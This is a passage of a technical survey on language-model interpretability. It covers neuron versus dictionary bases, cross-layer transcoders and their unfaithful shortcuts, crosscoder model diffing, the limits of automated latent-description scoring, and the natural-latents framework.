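Individual neurons also aren't dedicated to specific things such as word pairs. For 1,500 pairs like "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the single unit in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of pairs when the units were transcoder latents and for none when they were neurons. The neurons do carry the information collectively, since classifiers that use them detect the pairs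 almost perfectly.

It's harder to say whether the network treats each pair as a unit. A common word pair is much like the repeated point (1, 1) in the absolute-value layer, where sparsity alone produced a separate latent. The result also depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder had matching latents for 21.7% of pairs, and an ordinary TopK transcoder had them for 2.6%.

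A more convincing case for transcoders is Gemma 3 4B's translation of the Russian word for "red", during which three neurons in one layer are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". In one of the transcoders, some latents combine two to four neurons and respond only to "red". People hope a dictionary will do this with polysemantic neurons, though this is a single example.

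### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared how many neurons and how many SAE latents are needed to explain subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "are" or "is" follows "The parents". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and set all others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost the whole difference between the right and wrong verb, about as few units as SAEs needed. This is evidence against neurons being poor units, since explanations built from poor units should need far more parts than explanations built from SAE latents.

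Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the entries of the layer's output y instead of the neurons' own values. Circuits built from those entries were about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons' values, unlike the entries of y, form a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other axes. For example, a ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating them by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the choice of axes changes what the layer computes. No such function acts separately on each entry of y, so in principle other axes would serve equally well there.

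Neurons can also reveal intermediate steps. For the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with clear descriptions, and sorted those into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, while suppressing a group for the general idea of a state didn't change the top answer. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron switched the model's answer from the capital to the state. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

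### Are neurons a privileged dictionary?

An analyst who uses neurons as the dictionary avoids most of the choices that make other dictionaries look like conventions. There is no random seed, dictionary size or sparsity penalty to set, and keeping every neuron reproduces the layer exactly. But a sparse account still requires some choices. Most neurons in these models have a nonzero value on every token, so Shabalin and Piotrowski had to decide how many to keep (between 32 and 128), and they chose to count positive and negative values separately. The residual stream, where researchers trained most of the SAEs discussed so far, has no neurons of this kind.

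A deeper problem is that a layer's neurons may be real parts without being good units of explanation. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate an 8,192-neuron layer of their sparse network, with an error of 7.8% of the variance. It took about 150 of the original neurons to account for 80% of the activity of each neuron in the smaller layer. One of these smaller-layer neurons responded to four unrelated patterns, including ones involving body parts and time expressions. Everything the smaller layer does goes through its 1,024 neurons, but the original neurons give a much more readable account of nearly the same function.

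A layer's function doesn't determine its neurons either. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a copy of a Gemma layer with the same architecture and width. The copy reproduced 97.7% of the variance in the output but matched only 72.6% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.7. Neurons are therefore privileged for describing which parts this particular network computes with, but they are only one of several possible decompositions for describing what the layer computes.

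Results from both the small sparse network and the ordinary models suggest that training a dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input makes the latents more like the layer's own neurons. This is an advantage over training it to reconstruct the output, because the neurons exist before anyone trains a dictionary. But people train transcoders to find features that are spread over many neurons, and neither experiment shows that transcoders can do this reliably. The true parts of the sparse network were its neurons, and the latents with the best evidence in the ordinary models were mostly copies of neurons, which an analyst could have had without any training. A more direct test would be to train a transcoder on the 1,024-neuron imitation and see whether it recovers the 8,192 original vectors.

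Another option is to train networks whose neurons are sparse from the start, so that nobody has to recover the parts afterwards. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 small models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted the loss as

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the number of neurons per dimension of the residual stream. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight requires only about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss. In the widest model with eight active, however, 23% of the neurons almost never fired, and nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models trained on ordinary text.

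Even then, the parts needn't be atomic. One neuron in the sparse network fires on "listen" in phrases such as "did not listen". The neuron is a real part of the network, because the layer's output is by construction a sum that includes the neuron's vector. But it combines listening with negation, much as a latent for blue squares combines a color with a shape.

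## Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Each latent in an SAE or a single-layer transcoder belongs to one layer. When a network carries the same information through many layers, separate dictionaries represent it with a new latent in each one. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes two features that are present in five consecutive layers and that the network combines into a third feature from the third layer on. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these three features, and most of the connections between the latents would only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next.

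Lindsey and colleagues proposed counting each feature once by training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on all the layers together. If aˡ is the activation vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Σₗ W_encˡ aˡ + b_enc)

âˡ = W_decˡ f + b_decˡ

loss = Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖)

Each latent i has one value fᵢ but a separate decoder direction dᵢˡ for every layer. Two layers therefore share a latent if it helps reconstruct the activations of both on the same inputs, even if its directions in them differ. In an 18-layer model, most latents' directions changed substantially from layer to layer, so matching latents by direction would have given a different count.

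A latent that writes to many layers may read from only a few. *fmxcoders* reports that in standard crosscoders the decoder lengths are spread evenly across layers, but one or two layers effectively determine each latent's value.

The penalty sums the lengths of a latent's decoder directions across layers. Lindsey and colleagues also considered joining these directions into one long vector and using its length, √(Σₗ ‖dᵢˡ‖²). This length gives a better trade-off between error and the total number of active latents, while the sum is better for finding latents specific to one layer or model.

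### Writing to all later layers

A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to computation. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the feedforward output yˡ of that layer and every later one:

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

Here aᵏ lists the values of the latents that read at layer k. The sparsity penalty for a latent with value a is λ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a), where ‖d‖ is the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active latents.

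Ameisen and colleagues used these latents to draw attribution graphs, which show how the tokens of a prompt lead to the output through active latents. Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes through no error nodes.

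| Transcoder (10 million latents) | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 steps |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 steps |

The large gain in the replacement score is about what the shorter paths alone would produce. If each step avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them with probability 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, and a path of 3.7 steps with probability 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score whether or not the network's own computation is that short.

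Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder removed this repetition by merging the chain into latents at layer 1. But in the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the interaction occurs in the network itself.

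### A network that takes two steps

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested the risk on a small network whose weights they set by hand. It has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

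i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer computes i from the first layer's outputs, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

A transcoder can replace this with a lookup table. A latent with value ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. In a cross-layer transcoder, this latent can write the correct values of e and g to the first layer's output and of i to the second layer's output. Twelve such latents, one for each input on which any neuron is active, reconstruct both layers exactly. The table below gives averages over the 16 inputs, where each penalty is a latent's value times its decoder length, before any tanh.

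| Dictionary | Active latents | Penalty, joined length | Penalty, summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the five neurons | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Lookup table for the first layer, separate latent for i | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Lookup table for both layers | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.10 |

A per-layer transcoder can use the second dictionary, which already misdescribes the first layer. Only a cross-layer transcoder can use the third, which also skips the second step. Once a latent is active, writing to another layer doesn't increase the number of active latents and adds little to the joined length. A latent that writes equally strongly to nine layers has only three times the joined length of one that writes at that strength to a single layer. Summing the lengths instead removes the reward for skipping but only produces a tie, because the loss still doesn't favor the step the network actually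 takes.

The transcoder Lange and colleagues trained learned a somewhat different lookup table. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight latents in the first layer, and its second-layer latents were never active. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same data learned a second-layer latent that reads e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to zero after the first layer reduces the network's i to 0, but the lookup table still writes 1.

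One reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than ±1. Lange answered that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two networks could multiply any numbers correctly by different procedures. The lookup table in this example also fails the reader's weaker test. For the input (1, −1, 1, −0.5), the network gives e = 1 and i = 0.5, while the twelve-latent table gives 0.5 for both.

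### Signs of skipping in language models

The evidence from language models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with 10,000 latents per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the per-layer transcoder had similar numbers throughout. On Gemma-2-2B, latents in the first two layers accounted for nearly all the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison used public transcoders from two teams, so other differences in training may partly explain the result.

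They also examined how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software license. The per-layer graph contained latents for words such as "sell" and "selling", and others for lists of present-tense verbs. The list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the list latents and connected the output mostly to latents in the first two layers. An analyst would conclude from the per-layer graph that the model combines general grammar with a memorized correction, but from the cross-layer graph that it has simply memorized the license.

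The steering results are a good reason to think the model uses something like the verb latents, which would mean the cross-layer graph is missing a step. But as another reader pointed out, one missing latent could be an ordinary gap in a dictionary. Lange and colleagues also grant that the per-layer transcoder might be adding structure that isn't in the model.

One suggestion is to penalize the sum of the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors instead of the length of their concatenation. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed over layers. That isn't surprising if the penalty still passes through tanh, because it then remains close to a count of active latents, and minimizing that count favors skipping layers.

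In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the sparsity rule affects where latents appear. They trained cross-layer transcoders on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 360 active latents per token. One rule kept ten latents in each layer. The other ranked latents from all layers together, by value times the length of their joined decoder vectors, and kept the top 360.

| | Ten per layer | Pooled |
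|---|---|---|
| Active latents in layer 3 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Active latents in layer 16 | 10 | 14.4 |
| Active latents in layer 36 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained variance | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |

Both columns describe the same network, and the reconstructions are almost equally good, but an analyst who used the pooled rule might conclude that little happens in the last layer. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the low number there to earlier latents that partly reconstruct the layer's output. They cite Lange and colleagues to explain why early layers get more latents than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest. But the pooled rule gave the most latents to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, so the concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 isn't universal.

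The higher replacement score isn't enough to tell which allocation is closer to the network's own. A third transcoder, trained with a JumpReLU penalty, left 32.2% of the variance unexplained but scored 0.589, higher than the ten-per-layer rule. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active latents, which give the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

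A crosscoder can also span two models instead of several layers, such as a base model trained to predict text and a chat model fine-tuned from it to answer users. Each latent then has one decoder direction per model. If a latent's direction for the base model has shrunk to zero, the latent appears to represent something the model learned during fine-tuning.

Lindsey and colleagues tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet with a million latents. The latents fell into clear shared, base-only and chat-only groups, with four to five thousand in each of the last two. Most of these exclusive latents were hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) later found that exclusive latents tend to fire more often than shared ones and respond to a larger number of unrelated things.

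*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one.

The first, complete shrinkage, occurs when the penalty removes a weak contribution entirely. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. Minimizing squared error plus λ times the length of what the latent adds shortens each contribution by λ/2, stopping at zero. If λ is 0.4, the latent adds a vector of length 0.8 in the chat model and nothing in the base model.

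In the second, latent decoupling, two exclusive latents replace one shared latent. A shared latent with value α and a decoder direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of α(1 + 1) = 2α. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same value give the same reconstruction and have the same combined penalty, α(0 + 1) + α(1 + 0) = 2α. As in the XOR network, a penalty that sums the lengths doesn't favor either decomposition. If the concept is also sometimes active in only one of the models, describing it properly takes three latents (one shared and two exclusive), but two exclusive latents achieve the same loss and free a latent for something else.

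Counting active latents breaks this tie, because a shared latent counts once and the pair counts twice. Minder and colleagues therefore trained BatchTopK crosscoders as well. To check whether a latent was really exclusive, they found the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits each model's activations, and computed

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Computing the ratio separately on the crosscoder's errors and on its reconstructions distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling, because a concept lost to shrinkage is still in the base model's error, while a decoupled concept is in the reconstruction of that model's activations.

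The table counts latents whose base direction is at most a fifth as long as their fine-tuned direction. It treats those with a ratio above 0.6 as false.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
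| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty produced about two-thirds of the apparently new latents in the Gemma chat model, so the three clear groups are weak evidence that fine-tuning adds separate concepts.

A test of the network's output would not have revealed this. Minder and colleagues added the crosscoder's account of the difference between the models to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With either crosscoder, this reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they measured. The crosscoders differed in which latents produced this reduction. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that looked most exclusive by decoder length and split them into a more exclusive half and a less exclusive half. With BatchTopK, the more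 exclusive half reduced the divergence on those nine tokens by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, the more exclusive half did no better than the other.

BatchTopK is itself biased toward shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one model. This may partly explain why BatchTopK produced no exclusive latents for the medical and reasoning models. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, the number of exclusive latents rose, but so did decoupling, and they found no additional latents that were genuinely exclusive.

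### Choosing what to span

The choice of penalty leaves open which layers or models should share a dictionary. Lange and colleagues suggest letting latents write only to nearby layers, for example the next five, to prevent the longest shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier varied the window in crosscoders from one layer to all 18. The loss changed fairly steadily as the window widened, with no clear point where widening stopped helping, so it gave no basis for choosing a particular span.

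The analyst also decides what makes two latents the same. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose decoder directions had a cosine above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were strongly active mostly on different text. If a concept is identified by its direction, fine-tuning kept these concepts and changed when the model uses them. In a crosscoder, a concept is identified by the inputs on which it is active, so each pair appears as one concept lost and another gained.

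## Human interpretability and descriptions of untrained networks

People decompose activations to understand a network, so it is natural to prefer a dictionary whose latents they can understand. There is also an argument that readable latents are more likely to be real. Suppose a latent is active on citations of court cases and almost nowhere else. Very few of the ways to pick thousands of tokens from billions match a concept people already have, so the match is unlikely to be an accident. But the argument works only if nothing other than the network's learned computation tends to produce readable latents.

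### How a language model scores a latent

A large dictionary has too many latents for people to read, so language models usually write and test the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the network on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
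2. Show a language model 40 excerpts that activate the latent, each 32 tokens long and with the active tokens marked, and ask it for a short description.
3. Give a language model only the description and some further excerpts, and ask which of them activate the latent.
4. Compare its answers with the latent's actual activity.

In detection scoring, the model judges whole excerpts. EleutherAI, the research group behind the procedure, shows it five at a time. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they are the right ones. In simulation, an older method, the model estimates the latent's strength on every token, which costs at least five times as much.

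Suppose a detection test uses 100 excerpts that activate a latent and 100 that don't. If the model correctly accepts 80 of the first group and correctly rejects 90 of the second, it is right 170 times out of 200, a detection score of 0.85. Accepting every excerpt would score 0.5.

A description can score 0.85 and still be far too broad. If the latent is active in one excerpt in 10,000, a million excerpts contain 100 that activate it. At the same error rates, the model would accept 80 of those 100, along with about 100,000 excerpts that don't activate the latent.

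The scores agree fairly well with people's judgments. When people rated 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. But the scores depend on the analyst's settings. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations tend to miss weaker ones, while descriptions based on the whole range can be too vague. A smaller scoring model gives lower scores. A low score can also come from a problem with the description rather than the latent. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, got better descriptions from an agent that tested competing hypotheses than from a single attempt.

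### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether readable latents require a trained network at all. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of its training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
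- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them mainly by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the scoring model rates a correctly marked excerpt above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Average scores were similar for the trained and random networks and much lower for the control.

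They also published results for individual latents, two chosen at random from every fourth layer of the largest model. The table shows averages of these results, with the score averaged over layers 0 to 16.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layer 0 | Token entropy, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
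| Trained, noise as input | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Each score averages only ten latents and each entropy only two, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.83 could easily be chance.

Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens, and is zero if the latent responds to only one. This measure did separate the networks, rising with depth in trained models but staying low in random ones. One latent in a random network responded to "tasks", and another to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A latent at layer 16 of the trained model responded to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers in addresses, and its description still scored 0.96. Heap and colleagues found that latents like this, with varied tokens but an accurate description, were characteristic of trained networks. Entropy alone wouldn't be a good criterion, though, because the noise control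 had the highest entropy.

Some descriptions that look wrong scored highly. In the random network with trained embeddings, all five published examples for one latent contain words ending in "unted", such as "vaunted" and "haunted". The language model described the latent as responding to "ol", often as a suffix, and the description scored 0.93. Perhaps the mention of a suffix was enough of a clue.

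The interpretability score also barely reflected the quality of the dictionary. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained small SAEs with twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time, whereas the SAEs in the main experiments had 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active. The small SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing activations and preserving the network's predictions, but their interpretability scores were similar, so the scores would have given an analyst little reason to prefer the larger SAEs.

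Human inspection may be more discriminating. Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, but couldn't make much sense of the others.

The first version of the paper said the results suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The later version says only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs give insight into learned computation. The entropy results support the later wording, because the trained and random networks' latents differed in a way the average score didn't capture.

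### How text alone makes latents readable

A random network can pass on structure that it didn't learn. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z lists which directions are active and how strongly. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same. An SAE that recovers z after the multiplication will therefore have latents that are active on the same inputs as before and are just as easy to describe.

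At the network's input, z can simply record which token is present. The word "tasks" always enters as the same vector, which W maps to the same output, so a latent aligned with that output responds to "tasks". This works even with random embeddings, as long as each token always has the same one. The noise control removes this fixed pairing of token and vector, which is consistent with its near-chance scores.

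Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, which may add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and pure noise through a small random network. At the same explained variance, SAEs could encode the sparse data much more sparsely than the noise at the network's input, but the difference was much smaller at its output. They don't know whether preserved structure or added structure matters more in random transformers.

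A latent can be readable for reasons that don't involve learned computation. The latent for "tasks" correctly describes something present in the random network's activations, but the network hasn't learned to use it. Many latents that appear under only one random seed are also readable, as are many with the frozen random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested, though both kinds are weak candidates for units.

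### One concept in two scripts

Even when a description fits the excerpts it came from, the latent may not respond to the described concept in other text. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting between them is mechanical and loses nothing, so Karne could change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning fixed.

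The experiment ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which latents were active at the last token. Many latents seem to respond to meaning. On average, 39% of the latents active on either an English sentence or a Russian paraphrase of it were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

Karne then selected latents that were active on both members of such a pair and had labels describing content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "political leaders". The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

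| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to how the latents were selected. Each latent had to be active on an English and a Russian version of the sentence, which favors those languages, so Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the scripts doesn't have this problem. At layer 53, latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, and meaning can't explain the difference.

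It is less clear that the labels cause the misses. Two labeling models gave nearly the same ratio, and the results hardly changed when Karne included latents whose labels didn't describe content. The misses therefore seem to be a property of the latents that the labels don't mention. Some could also come from the dictionary, since the SAEs had only 10–20 active latents and another latent may have been active instead, as in feature absorption. Karne notes that this could be a more general latent, but didn't check.

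Ordinary scoring would rarely expose the problem. Serbian accounts for roughly 0.25% of web pages, so 200 excerpts drawn at random from the web would include an average of about 0.5 in Serbian. A dictionary could therefore score very well with latents that track "Olympic athletes" mainly in the languages and scripts most common in the network's training data.

### Describing a direction without the text

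One possible check on these labels is to describe a latent from its decoder direction instead of from excerpts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the direction to a language model's activations while the model reads a fixed prompt, and trains the model's later layers to write the description. With 24,000 training examples from one SAE for Gemma 3 27B, the descriptions agreed with existing labels for 51% of unseen latents at layer 16 and 25% at layer 53.

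This shows that a direction carries usable information about when its latent is active. But it isn't an independent check on the labels, because the training examples and the reference answers both come from the excerpt-based method. If those labels routinely leave out a limitation, as Karne's results suggest, the model will learn to leave it out too and score well for doing so. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that a description is correct.

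The method is no better at finding units. Adding several directions at once led the model to describe a combination of their meanings, so a latent for blue squares could be described as clearly as separate latents for "blue" and "square".

Natural language autoencoders come closer to an independent check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes them as replacing the learned dictionary with ordinary English. One model turns an activation vector into a description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from it. Anthropic explains in *natural language autoencoders* that it uses reconstruction because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly.

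Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave SAE decoder directions to the describing model and got passable labels for some latents, though the model hadn't been trained on SAE labels. They call the test unscientific and don't know why it works. When they instead gave existing labels to the reconstructing model, its output almost never resembled the corresponding decoder direction.

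Successful reconstruction wouldn't show that the descriptions are good either, because a text can identify an activation without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

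### Concepts that people lack

All these methods express latents in human terms, but a network has no obvious need to use human concepts. Suppose a chess network evaluates positions partly by a property that no player has noticed. If a dictionary had a latent for that property, the latent would score poorly on interpretability. Another dictionary might spread the same information over latents for open files, passed pawns and exposed kings, and score much higher. Someone choosing by interpretability would pick the second dictionary, even though the first has a latent for the property the network uses. Always choosing this way would favor human concepts whether or not networks use them.

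Some evidence suggests that the units a network computes with are not always the easiest to interpret. Paulo and colleagues found that neurons score well below SAE latents on interpretability, even when only the most active neurons are counted, although a feedforward layer does compute with its neurons.

Readability also depends on whether the interpreter looks at what activates a latent or at how the latent affects the output. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent had a detection score of only 0.6, but strengthening it made the model produce words about reputation. Paulo and colleagues found that latents with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects on the output. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in a structured language instead of free English, with similar accuracy.

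These results don't show that networks rely heavily on concepts people lack. A latent may score poorly because it responds to long stretches of text that a 32-token excerpt can't show, because its concept takes many words to express, or because it doesn't correspond to any real unit in the network. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those by the weaker Llama 3.1 70B and those by people. But language models learn their vocabulary from human writing, so they may lack the same concepts people do.

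A more modest defense is that interpretability can break ties between dictionaries that other tests have already shown to be faithful. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same plane exactly, and people choose whichever makes a problem easier to understand. Likewise, if two sets of directions cover a plane in the activations equally well, an analyst may as well use the set whose directions are easier to name. This choice doesn't assume that those directions are special to the network, so the results on random networks don't count against it.

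Exact ties are rare in practice, however. If one dictionary is slightly more faithful and another slightly more readable, the analyst has to decide how much faithfulness to give up for readability. Using readability to break ties also depends on the earlier tests being strict enough. The dictionary of animals for the drawing network would pass any output test on the training data, and "giraffe" is at least as easy to recognize as a particular degree of furriness, so an analyst could choose the animal dictionary for its readability.

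## Convergence across networks and natural abstractions

Choosing latents that people can understand makes most sense if networks use the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, holds that the world itself favors certain concepts, so many different learners end up with roughly the same ones. If this is right, an analyst could prefer the latents that match those concepts, for a reason that doesn't depend on any loss function.

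Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction. A container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but almost the only thing you can learn about one region from a distant region is its temperature. Any learner that predicts one region from the other needs the temperature, whatever the learner's architecture.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, express what is special about temperature as two conditions. Their "natural latent" is a variable Λ in a model of the world, not an entry in a dictionary. For a system with two parts, X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

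mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that the parts are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. (H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.)

The bias of a coin flipped 1,000 times nearly meets both conditions. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. A single flip gives very little information about the bias, but if we treat the first and last 500 flips as the two parts, each part gives an estimate that is typically within about two percentage points of the true bias.

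No finite number of flips reveals the exact bias, so suppose we only ask which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 it falls in. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries 3.3 bits, and either half of the flips leaves only about 0.4 bits of it uncertain. But the halves are not quite independent given this rounded bias, because many heads in one half suggest a bias near the top of its tenth, which makes heads more likely in the other half. Finer rounding improves mediation by bringing the halves closer to independence, but it worsens redundancy because each half leaves more of the answer uncertain.

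### A guarantee of translation

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of a system, agree on the boundary between them, and each explain the parts with their own variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

To prove this, suppose Alice's variable is redundant, so it can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's variable, so the results of the two computations are too. But the results are always equal, so Bob's variable must determine them. Conversely, Bob could choose either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the parts independent. Alice's variable is a function of both only if it is redundant.

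If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. Among the proposals so far, this is the only uniqueness result that depends on how parts of the world are related. Unlike the uniqueness theorems for sparse codes, it doesn't involve a dictionary or a sparsity level.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. If a mediating variable has an error of ε_med bits and a redundant one has an error of at most ε_red, the mediating variable leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant one. Wentworth and Lorell apply this bound to two batches of 1,000 coin flips, using the majority result of the first batch as the redundant variable. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, and the coin's bias mediates exactly, so the bias can leave at most about 0.12 bits.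 It actually leaves about 0.04. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, which is a reason to group the flips into two batches.

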